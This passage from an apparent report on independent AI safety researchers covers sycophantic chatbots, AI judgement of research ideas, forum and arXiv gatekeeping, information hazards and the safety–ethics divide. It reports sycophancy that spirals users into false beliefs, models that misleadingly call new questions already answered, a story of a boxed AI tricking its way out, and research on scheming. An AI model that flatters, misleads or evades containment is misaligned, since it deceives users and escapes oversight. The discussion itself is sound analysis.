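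She misjudged the model, but better reasoning may not be a complete defence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) modelled users who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even these users became confident in false beliefs more often once the chatbot's sycophancy reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Warning users about sycophancy reduced the problem but was unlikely to end it. Preventing the chatbot from making false statements wasn't enough either, presumably because a one-sided selection of facts can also mislead.

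By 2025, enough people were announcing discoveries made with LLMs that a LessWrong user wrote a guide for them, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025). It lists some warning signs: a long conversation or a memory feature, no earlier peer-reviewed work in the area, words such as "recursive" and "quantum", and a model that praises the author as well as the idea. It then proposes three checks, starting with the easiest.

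The first check is to give a written summary to a leading model that has never seen the idea, with memory and personalisation off, and ask whether the project is valid and new and whether the mathematics is right. The prompt should leave out whose project it is, because models tend to praise work that users present as their own. The researcher should decide beforehand how much the answer will count, and avoid showing a critical answer to the model they had been working with, which will probably argue against it.

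The second check is an experiment. The researcher makes a specific, quantitative prediction, designs a test that could prove it wrong, and registers the prediction publicly before running the test. If the idea survives, the third check is to publish the shortest and clearest version possible, with the data, and politely ask for comments. Asking other people comes last because scientists already receive many supposed breakthroughs.

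Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or experiment. Someone might build an instrument, or find a simpler theory with the same predictions as the old one. Steiner thought it more important that authors know the state of the art and do the hard work of making an idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that readers who had already fooled themselves would seize on any exception.

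Another commenter pointed out that the prompt has no question about whether anyone needs the answer, which was also Eth's first warning. A third, who reviews conference papers, often saw results that were correct but uninteresting. This seems to be a real gap in the guide that would be easy to fill by adding a question about which field would use the result and for what.

The results of the first check also depended heavily on the model. When eggsyntax tried the prompt on three posts that LessWrong had rejected, the responses were mostly critical and fairly reasonable. Another user tried it on a deliberately dubious essay claiming that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response was lavish praise, while GPT-5's was more critical.

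### What current models can judge

Those models are now more than a year old, and one commenter's claim that AI models cannot produce or verify new ideas no longer holds. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models fixed research problems and had them choose and interpret experiments while a separate AI agent wrote the code, then compared them with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. The leading models' efficiency, measured by how little computing power their experiments needed to reach an expert's score, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A researcher with a clear problem but no colleague can therefore get rapidly improving advice on what to try next.

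Models can also give useful feedback on a finished draft. In late 2025, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) surveyed authors and reviewers for *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Across 5,834 responses, they rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. The AI reviews cost less than a dollar each.

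However, the organisers had found that simply asking a model for a review gave poor results. Their system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check claims and then criticised its own review. Respondents thought it made too much of minor issues, and about half the reviewers said it had missed something a human would probably have caught. The respondents were volunteers, and few of them faced the independent researcher's usual alternative of no review at all.

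Plans are harder to judge than finished papers because there are no results to check. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas from 12 fields. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another and a correlation of 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's. Since the experts agreed only moderately, nobody should probably rely too heavily on one colleague's opinion. On most questions, Astra agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert would. The exception was soundness, roughly whether the plan holds up, which is where an isolated researcher most needs help.

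*SoundnessBench* (2026) tested 12 models on this question, using proposals that conference reviewers had effectively already graded. The models approved 74% of the weak proposals and 92% of the strong ones. Several people who commented on the 2025 guide recommended telling a model to be harsh. With a harsh prompt, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected more proposals without judging them much better. It rejected 94% of the weak proposals but recognised only 19% of the strong ones. Those two success rates average about 57%, compared with 59% for all the models with the ordinary prompt and 50% for guessing.

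Two other studies found weak or moderate agreement between AI judges and experts. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. No AI judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with theirs, though the judges were 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 14 AI judges matched experts' overall preferences between proposals 60% to 73% of the time. Stronger models did better in *InsightPro*, so these figures may already understate what the best models can do.

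Models seem less reliable at choosing what to work on. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals scored only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that the fields went on to pursue. An idea that nobody pursued might still be good, but experts who didn't know the source rated those proposals lowest. Several of the models were small and cheap.

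*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested stronger models and got more favorable results. The models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, and AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. But the study found no evidence that the experiment a model ranked first was better than the one it wrote down first. A researcher could reasonably use such a model to generate options and then ask a person which to pick.

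Current models can also discourage a researcher who has found a good question. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had studied them. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly called 98% of them unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time and usually described related work as having mostly answered the question. The gap between yes-or-no and ordinary answers was at least 30 percentage points for all six leading systems, and it tended to be larger for more capable models.

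Nobody has measured how many researchers drop good questions as a result. Zyskind used other AI models as stand-in readers, and they almost never recommended abandoning a project, but a researcher with no colleague to contradict the answer might be more easily discouraged. The remedy, which resembles the first check in the 2025 guide, is to ask for a yes or no in a fresh conversation and then have the model compare each cited paper with the question separately. This method raised Astra's rate of plain statements from 8% to 95%. It would not have saved Anaeli V.'s project, because the competing work wasn't public.

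## How unaffiliated authors get their work read

Independent researchers can post their work on a personal website without approval, but few people will find it there. To reach other researchers, they usually need LessWrong, the EA Forum, the Alignment Forum or arXiv, a free website where scientists post preprints (papers made public before peer review). All four screen newcomers in some way. Several of these checks have become stricter since 2025 because an AI model can produce a long, respectable-looking paper in minutes and moderators can't keep up.

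### A first post on the forums

A LessWrong moderator reviews each new user's first post or comment before it appears. If the moderator rejects it, the author usually gets an explanation and the piece goes onto a public page of rejected work. *[New] Rejected Content Section*, which introduced that page in 2023, explained that letting weak posts through for users to vote down had wasted many people's time, while blocking posts privately meant nobody could catch the moderators' mistakes. The moderators also told newcomers to worry less about submitting, since a note from one moderator hurts less than downvotes from a crowd.

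The moderators' standard reasons for rejecting posts on AI include repeating introductory material, ignoring earlier arguments that regular readers know well, attacking a position without identifying anyone who holds it, and taking too long to reach the point. A colleague who had followed the field for a few years would catch most of these problems in a draft. The moderators recommend a short first post, so that nobody writes thousands of words before learning about a basic flaw. One moderator, who was reviewing many submissions a day, asked authors to make the main point and the intended audience clear in about three sentences.

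Expertise in another field may not be enough to get a first post approved on LessWrong. Moderators are more likely to approve one that shows an understanding of the site's own ideas about good reasoning, though strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, according to *[Feedback please] New User's Guide to LessWrong*. An epidemiologist with a good argument about pandemics might never have heard of the essays that set out those ideas.

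In March 2025, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allowed established users to write with a language model's help if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. They were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. A note added to the policy bars first-time writers from using any AI-written text.

LessWrong adopted a stricter policy in March 2026, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors now have to put AI-written text in a marked block that names the model. This includes human drafts that a model has substantially revised and model drafts that a person has edited. Computer code, light editing and help with research are exempt. Detection software scores each post, and the site automatically rejects those above a threshold. The moderators extended this check from new users to established ones and lowered the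 threshold.

The moderators justified the policy by comparing writing to testimony. A reader who asks why an author is so sure of a claim expects the author to have a reason, but an author who let a model write the sentence may find on rereading it that they aren't sure at all. The moderators also admitted that the 2025 rule had worked as a near-ban, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

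Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model rewrite it in the style of his earlier writing, and then edits the result. He thought the policy would have required labels on several of his most popular posts, and that readers would probably have taken the labels as a warning to skip them. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and that the detector had scored them at zero. They also said that authors who stood behind a heavily edited post could ask for an exemption before publishing.

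That settled the matter for Nanda. Newcomers can also write to the moderators, but they have no record of good posts to point to. After reading the public list of rejections, one new member worried that honest writers with a formal style might be mistaken for AI. Two commercial detectors had rated three papers this person wrote without AI as 55% to 70% likely to be AI-written. LessWrong uses a different detector, so these scores don't show how often it makes the same mistake.

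The EA Forum leaves more of the filtering to its readers. A moderator checks each newcomer's first post, mainly to stop spam. Since July 3, 2026, software has also labelled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or left them unlabelled. Before that, authors had to disclose their use of AI. Scrupulous people disclosed trivial help, while others posted barely edited AI text and claimed to have revised it substantially. Authors can save a draft to see which label it will get, and can dispute the label with the moderators.

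One user objected that these labels show who wrote the words, but not whether anyone checked the claims, which matters more. Someone who carefully verifies a model's draft gets a label, while someone who repeats a model's mistakes in their own words does not. Another user answered that votes can deal with bad arguments, but without labels readers can't know whether they are talking to a person. The labels may well be worth having for that purpose, but the first user is right that they are weak evidence of quality.

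The difference between the two sites matters a lot to researchers who are not confident in English. Someone in São Paulo who drafts in Portuguese and has a model produce the English version can publish it on the EA Forum with a label, but the same text would break LessWrong's rule for first posts.

### Joining the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum shares its software and user accounts with LessWrong, but only members can post there without review. According to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, it had between 50 and 100 members in 2021. Working on alignment full-time is not enough to qualify. The administrators are likely to offer someone membership only after several existing members are excited to see that person's work.

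Membership in the Alignment Forum is hard to get partly because members also act as curators. Any member can promote a LessWrong post to the Forum, as *Welcome and FAQ* explains, and the post's author can then answer comments there. Non-members have also been able to submit work directly since August 2021, though a decision may take a few days.

This system helps people without a position because it doesn't require a degree or a university address, and a stranger's LessWrong post can reach leading researchers within days if one member likes it. But the author has little control over whether that happens. One user complained that the standards for promotion were unclear and asked whether an author could do anything besides post and wait. A good post that no member opens the week it appears may never reach the forum, and its author won't know whether members disliked it or missed it.

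### Getting a paper onto arXiv

Many academics who never open LessWrong search arXiv regularly, and papers there are easy to cite. Volunteer moderators check that a paper suits its subject area, meets basic scholarly standards and might interest researchers in that field, but they do not peer review it.

The volume of submissions has made even this difficult. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Over the past year or so, arXiv has responded by limiting what people can submit, who can submit it and how often.

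The first limit applied to arXiv's computer science section, which receives much of the research on AI. Since October 2025, the section has considered review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced the change. A review article surveys existing research, and a position paper argues for a point of view. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", 404 Media reported. arXiv had never had to take such papers, but its moderators had accepted some that were of academic interest and came from known researchers.

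The peer review requirement for surveys and position papers probably affects independent AI safety researchers more than most authors. These papers need no laboratory and little computing power, so they suit people working alone. An independent researcher who has compared 40 proposals for regulating AI now has to get the comparison through peer review before posting it, or post it somewhere else.

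### Finding an endorser

Endorsement is a bigger obstacle for many people. Since January 21, 2026, an author submitting to a subject area for the first time has generally needed an established arXiv author in that field to vouch for them. Before that, an academic email address was enough, Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the change was mostly meant to discourage very junior, unskilled people from sending in rubbish.

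arXiv's new rule mainly extends the endorsement requirement to newcomers at universities. People without an academic address often needed an endorser already, so the direct effect on independent researchers is smaller than one reaction on Hacker News suggests. The user, mindcrime, supported arXiv's reasons but was distressed to think how much harder a first submission would become for independent researchers. The rule does stop them from getting in with an old university email account, and it probably also means that more people are asking the same endorsers for help.

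In mathematics, automatic endorsement requires both an institutional email address and claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*. An independent researcher with a co-authored paper but no institutional address still has to find an endorser.

arXiv recommends asking someone who knows both the author and the subject. A doctoral student can simply ask a supervisor. Someone without such a contact can look up recent arXiv papers that their own paper cites and follow a link under each abstract to see which of its authors can endorse. They then write to one of those people, perhaps attaching the draft. arXiv discourages writing to many people at once or chasing one person repeatedly. Endorsers don't have to confirm that the work is correct, only that it belongs in the subject area and that its author knows the basics.

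Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist, receives many of these requests and has published the steps he follows. The applicant must have a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity and send a complete draft. Monperrus skims the paper, then runs it through an AI review for basic soundness and clarity. His process is fairly generous to strangers because it doesn't require a mutual acquaintance or a university post, but it would exclude people who publish under a pseudonym, as many LessWrong users do.

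Other authors have found no way to get their papers onto arXiv. *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces an exchange between an independent researcher and arXiv's support staff from the days just before the new rule. The researcher argued that endorsement puts some people at an unfair disadvantage, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. They proposed that arXiv provisionally accept such papers while its staff reviewed them. By the researcher's account, the staff replied that they could not make exceptions and kept no list of endorsers beyond what the site shows, but they did not address the proposal.

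The proposal would move the work from endorsers to arXiv's staff, who are already short of time. But the complaint is valid, because endorsement, which is meant to test whether someone belongs to a scientific community, depends partly on whether they know anyone in it.

Some authors are turned away by more than one site. One had questioned Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini at length about the chance of an AI catastrophe and treated the answers as findings. The author said LessWrong rejected the paper because of a policy against work that treats chatbots as test subjects in this way. The author then advertised for an arXiv endorser. The paper may have had a weakness common in mistaken AI-assisted breakthroughs, but an author turned away by both sites would still have few other places to find out what was wrong with it.

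### Bans, caps and refusals without comments

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. The ban applies only when the evidence is beyond dispute, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. A moderator must document the problem and a section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal. After the ban, arXiv may require authors to submit only work that a reputable journal or conference has accepted. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv typically lifts this condition after three such papers.

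Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The policy poses little risk to careful authors, but people who work alone have nobody else to notice an invented reference. Working with others is also risky, because arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible for a paper.

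Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has let each person submit no more than two new papers in a calendar month and have no more than three under consideration at once. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who posts under that name, pointed out that rejected papers count towards the monthly limit but papers submitted by a co-author do not. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers, which delayed good papers by days or weeks.

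Few independent researchers finish two papers a month, so the cap should help them if it shortens the queue. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Boboris described the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools, so the rules may soon change again. SocArXiv, a smaller preprint server for the social sciences, once paused submissions of papers about AI.

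arXiv's refusals are also less useful to an isolated author than LessWrong's. Its moderators do not give feedback on papers, and authors who appeal get a final decision without comments. A doctoral student can take a refusal to a supervisor and ask what went wrong. An independent researcher has to guess whether the problem was the method, the topic, the writing or the subject area they chose.

A new journal might eventually fill some of this gap. In *An Alignment Journal*, the managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, describe plans to publish theoretical and conceptual work that deserves closer assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. They plan to pay reviewers and to publish each accepted paper with a reviewer's short guide to who should read it, what it contributes and what its limits are. Independent researchers would benefit from this attention,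 and peer-reviewed acceptance could help a survey or position paper onto arXiv. Riedel and MacKinlay acknowledge that the project could fail, for instance by becoming a bottleneck for people chasing status.

### Why readers favour people they know

Getting work onto a website does not guarantee readers. Busy researchers have to decide what to read before they know whether it is any good, and knowing the author helps. Alex Altair said that taking on someone he knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. He was talking about building a research team, but the same is true of choosing papers. The simple arithmetic below shows why, using invented numbers.

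Suppose a researcher receives 2,000 papers from strangers over several years, and 1 in 200 is good. That makes 10 good papers and 1,990 bad ones. The researcher skims each paper and passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. That leaves 9 good papers and 199 bad ones, so a paper that passes has about a 4% chance of being good. The researcher judges papers fairly well, but most that pass are still bad because so many bad ones arrive.

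Now suppose a trusted colleague recommends 2,000 papers and 1 in 10 is good, which makes 200 good papers and 1,800 bad ones. A reader who gave them the same quick look would pass 180 of each, so a paper that passed would have a 50% chance of being good. To do as well with the strangers' papers, the reader would have to pass only about 1 in 220 of the bad ones.

A researcher who reads only recommended papers is therefore using their time sensibly, but will miss all 10 of the good papers from strangers. If everyone in the field does the same, no one reads those papers. The arithmetic also assumes that colleagues recommend papers for their quality. If they mostly recommend their friends' work, the starting rate falls and much of the advantage disappears.

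AI-written papers make it harder for an unknown author's good work to get read. If the number of bad papers doubles while the number of good ones stays the same, a stranger's paper that passes the quick look has only about a 2% chance of being good. The quick look may also become less accurate. Clear, well-organised prose used to suggest that someone had spent time on a problem, and one LessWrong user described writing a piece oneself as a "proof-of-work" that AI largely removes. With the original number of bad papers, a quick look that passed 30% of them would lower the chance to about 1.5%.

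An unknown author could improve these odds by getting a paper through a second check. If the 208 papers that passed went through another check that was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 8 good papers and 20 bad ones would remain, so a paper that passed both would have a 29% chance of being good. In practice two checks often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. An approving comment from a respected forum user, a promotion to the Alignment Forum or a result that someone else has reproduced can each serve as a check. Getting one careful reader to vouch for a paper probably helps an unknown author more than sending it to 50 people.

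### When publishing might do harm

Sometimes an author should hesitate to share a finding that would interest readers, because it is an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines the term to include true information that would do harm directly or help somebody to do it.

Biosecurity has some of the clearest cases of information that can be dangerous to share. Bostrom distinguished specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, from general ideas, which can be dangerous even without the details because a capable person can learn from them what to try. Drawing attention to something already public can also be harmful. A worrying fact may go almost unnoticed among thousands of papers, and a well-meant article warning about it could lead the wrong person to it.

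Suppose a researcher working alone finds a kind of dangerous DNA order that companies' screening software tends to miss. If she publishes, the companies can fix the problem, other researchers can check her work, and governments may take screening more seriously. But anyone who wants to evade the screening can read the paper too. Whether publication does more good than harm depends on things she may not know, such as how quickly companies could respond, whether they already know about the gap, and how many people could exploit it.

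A scientist at a university could ask the head of the laboratory, a biosafety officer or a colleague with government contacts. An independent researcher may not know anyone suitable. She can't post the question on a forum without revealing at least part of the answer. If she writes to an expert she has never met, the expert probably gets many unsolicited messages and has good reason to doubt that a stranger has found anything important. She can't send her most convincing evidence, because that is the part she is worried about.

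The websites may not catch the problem for her. arXiv's listed reasons for declining a paper mostly concern scholarship, format and subject matter. Dangerous information isn't among them, although arXiv describes the list as incomplete.

Several people may also face the same decision without knowing about one another. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) analyses this situation. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member determines whether the action happens. People who judge publication harmful stay quiet, but their restraint achieves nothing if one person disagrees and publishes.

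If 10 people have each made the same discovery, which should not be published, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that all 10 keep it private is 0.95^10, or about 60%. There is therefore about a 40% chance that at least one of them publishes, although each has a 95% chance of deciding correctly. With 20 people, the chance that at least one publishes rises to about 64%.

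Consulting one colleague makes a large difference. Suppose each of the 10 has to consult another person, who also has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, and publishes only if both agree. Each pair then has a 0.25% chance of making the mistake, and the chance that any of the 10 publishes falls from 40% to about 2.5%. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because real colleagues share training and assumptions, so their errors are not independent. This is still a strong argument for having someone to talk to, because most of the risk comes from people who decide alone.

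Bostrom and his co-authors recommended discussing the decision with the others who face it, where possible. People who can't do that should be more reluctant to act than their own judgement suggests, since they may be the most optimistic member of the group. This advice is hard to apply in isolation, because a researcher who searches for her discovery and finds nothing may conclude that she is the first to make it, even if five others made it and kept quiet.

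Too much caution also does harm. If what the 10 people found were safe and useful to publish, waiting for a second opinion would delay it, and those with nobody to ask might never publish. A sensible compromise is to describe the general type of problem to a biosecurity organisation or an affected company, leave out the details, and ask who should hear the rest. This still depends on the recipient taking a stranger seriously enough to reply.

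Deciding whether to withhold a result can be harder for researchers who depend on grants, because if they withhold their best result, they have less to show a funder when the current grant runs out. A salaried researcher can keep a finding private for a year and still be paid.

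## Why risk researchers and outside fields rarely exchange ideas

Researchers on long-term risks often study the same problems as people in neighbouring fields, yet they seldom write papers together or discuss each other's arguments. The two groups publish in different places, use different terms, start from different assumptions and rely on different funders. Few people read far outside their own field, even though anyone can read a paper on arXiv. This lack of exchange probably hurts independent researchers more than most, since they have no colleague down the corridor who trained in another subject.

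Academic machine learning, the study of how computers learn from data, produced many of the techniques behind modern AI. AI ethics deals mainly with harm that AI systems already cause, such as hiring software that favours men. Disaster studies covers floods, famines and other catastrophes, and how people prepare for them and recover. The available measurements compare AI safety with machine learning or AI ethics, so it is harder to judge how isolated risk researchers are from disaster studies.

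### How they miss each other's work

The simplest reason is that the two groups read different things. AI ethics has its own conferences, machine learning researchers follow a few large ones, and much AI safety research appears first on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. In *Why don’t most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong?*, an academic philosopher described what their girlfriend had seen at a major machine learning conference. She judged that less than an eighteenth of the content was about safety, and nobody mentioned LessWrong or Eliezer Yudkowsky. An independent researcher who publishes only on the forums will therefore get few academic citations, and the specialists best able to spot a mistake may never see the work.

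Differences in vocabulary make earlier research hard to find. Safety researchers often study a model's inner workings under the name "mechanistic interpretability". AI ethics researchers have long studied the related problem of how to explain an automated decision to the person it affects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that the two fields share some methods. Someone who searches only for the safety term will miss much of the other work, and without a supervisor they may not learn that it exists.

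Risk researchers and people in other fields can disagree so much about starting assumptions that they never get to the evidence. In the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger recalled a kind of story that people tell on LessWrong. An AI system has no contact with the world except one yes-or-no question a day, but it notices tiny rounding errors in its own hardware, works out what the outside world is like and tricks its way out. The story depends on the assumption that the system could be arbitrarily intelligent, which many people reject. A researcher whose readers all accept that assumption won't hear the best objections to it.

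Safety and ethics researchers also explain failures differently. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers often blame a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers blame a society whose old injustices end up in the data. Some ethics researchers think that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. Some engineers think that calls for justice are too vague to build anything from. The names of the fields don't clearly separate them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider defining AI safety simply as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Most AI ethics would fit that definition, but they argue that people in AI safety often talk as if the field were something else.

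Differing standards of evidence are probably the hardest barrier to overcome. When the philosopher described Yudkowsky's ideas to machine learning researchers, they usually said they couldn't see how the ideas would work in mathematics or code. Many thought the ideas were too imprecise even to disprove. One reader replied that academics like a paper to make very few claims and support each with overwhelming evidence, because this gives critics something definite to attack. The philosopher accepted this but argued that an unprecedented danger may arrive before researchers can prove each small claim about it.

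Speculative work is defensible, but an independent researcher who writes only speculative pieces misses the detailed criticism that narrower claims would attract.

Funding and time pressure add to the separation. Researchers on grants from the risk community need to impress people who read its forums, and a paper at an ethics conference may do little for their next application. Many also think they have no time for academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

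Disaster researchers mostly study past events and ask why some people suffered more than others, while researchers on existential risk mostly study events that have never happened. Even so, someone working alone on how to feed people after a nuclear war could learn a lot from the failures of food aid in past famines. An hour with a famine specialist might save them months of work, but they may not know whom to ask, and the specialist may dismiss the subject as science fiction.

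### Counting collaborations and citations

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant. These papers had 20,690 authors. They then labelled papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed by their matching keywords, and mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

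Roytburg and Miller report that, among people who work only on safety or only on ethics, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same camp. If two camps of equal size worked together at random, the figure would be about 50%. But 51% of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists, so the divide may run through less of the field than the 83.1% suggests. One stray keyword could be enough to make an author "mixed", however, so many of these people may not have done serious work on both subjects.

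Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between safety authors and ethics authors, where each step links two people who have written a paper together. Five steps were enough to connect 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The two groups are therefore less connected than chance would predict, though the difference is fairly modest.

The study's most striking claim is that the links between the safety and ethics camps depend on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors sat on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two. But the figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration has little to do with the two camps and arises because a few prolific authors connect almost everyone in a network like this.

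Independent researchers hardly appear in these numbers. The study left out preprints and forum posts, and its network excluded anyone with only one paper at the 12 conferences. Independent researchers could easily be more isolated from AI ethics than the researchers in the network, but the study can't show whether they are.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how papers on AI ethics and AI safety treat the other field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from safety organisations. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored nearly all of them on how seriously they engaged with the other field's positions and how far they combined the two fields' ideas. It rated 95.4% low on both measures. Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined the two fields' concerns without discussing their disagreements, 59 combined the concerns and discussed the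 disagreements, and 32 mainly attacked the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. That seems too strong for many of the papers. For example, a researcher who makes image recognition more reliable in fog has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. It may be more telling that 75% of the ethics papers never mentioned AI safety and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned AI ethics. The scores are also approximate. When the two researchers rated 272 papers by hand, their initial agreement was only moderate, and it improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings.

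The exceptions mostly concern whose values an AI system should follow. Safety researchers have methods for training a model on people's preferences, and ethics researchers have spent years studying whose preferences should count. In contrast, about 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with making systems robust to errors and attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers did. An independent researcher who works on robustness is therefore unlikely to hear from anyone in AI ethics unless they make contact first.

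### What AI experts know about safety research

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether AI experts know the basic ideas of AI safety. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

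One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Safety researchers consider it elementary, but only 21% of the respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. For "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% knew no more than the name. The same was true of a third of respondents for the alignment problem itself.

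These figures look less serious when compared with the answers to Field's questions about ordinary machine learning. On one of those questions, 43% knew at most the name of "empirical risk minimization", a standard idea from the theory of how machines learn. Experts in a large field often don't know terms from other parts of it. Respondents who worked on AI safety were less familiar than the others with technical machine learning, especially the harder concepts.

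People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of Field's respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most of these readers won't understand an independent researcher who writes "instrumental convergence" without explaining it, but about half may already be inclined to agree if the researcher writes instead that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

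Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement, but the evidence is weak. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Some of that correlation could come from the safety researchers in the sample, who naturally know the terms and worry about the risks.

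Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and asked the same questions before and after. Opinions barely changed. Reading one short text is a mild treatment, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, the warnings should probably have had a clearer effect. The response rate was also low, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Field published the results in February 2025, and experts' views may have changed a lot since then.

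### The case against insularity

The risk community can meet most of a new researcher's needs without outside help. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities (online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions) and concluded that each helps sustain the others. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and spends the evenings reading safety papers. The student could do all this without a serious conversation with a critic.

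When somebody shared the paper on LessWrong, one reader complained that the introduction was hard to read and that they couldn't find the main point. The short exchange that followed was only about formatting. The reader was right that the paragraphs were long, but that style is common in the social sciences, and here it was enough to keep people from discussing the argument.

Transformer's article on insularity describes the possible downsides of this self-sufficiency. It draws on a 2023 LessWrong post by Krueger, who had asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They tended to give three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The first reason rarely applies to independent researchers, because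 they have few or no colleagues. The second is probably more of a problem for them, since they have no experienced co-author to teach them.

Researchers in natural language processing have complained that eager newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with established academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. An outsider commenting on Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) had seen something similar on LessWrong, where people were using the mathematics of complex systems to understand language models and discussing it as though the idea were new. Rediscovering a known method could use up most of a six-month grant.

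The most serious charge is that a close community may fool itself. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper on AI "scheming", where a system secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The researchers feared a repeat of the mistakes of ape-language studies in the 1970s, when several teams taught apes to use signs and reported that the animals were learning language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show this with a chimpanzee called Nim, but after studying video of the lessons, he concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers or responding to their prompts.

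The researchers who drew the comparison thought that people worried about AI might likewise read too much into a model's behaviour. They noted that most papers reporting such behaviour came from a small, overlapping group who already believed very powerful AI might be near. This is a reason to run stricter experiments, but it doesn't imply that scheming is imaginary. Outsiders could help by proposing more mundane explanations for surprising results, as long as the people running the experiments listen to them.

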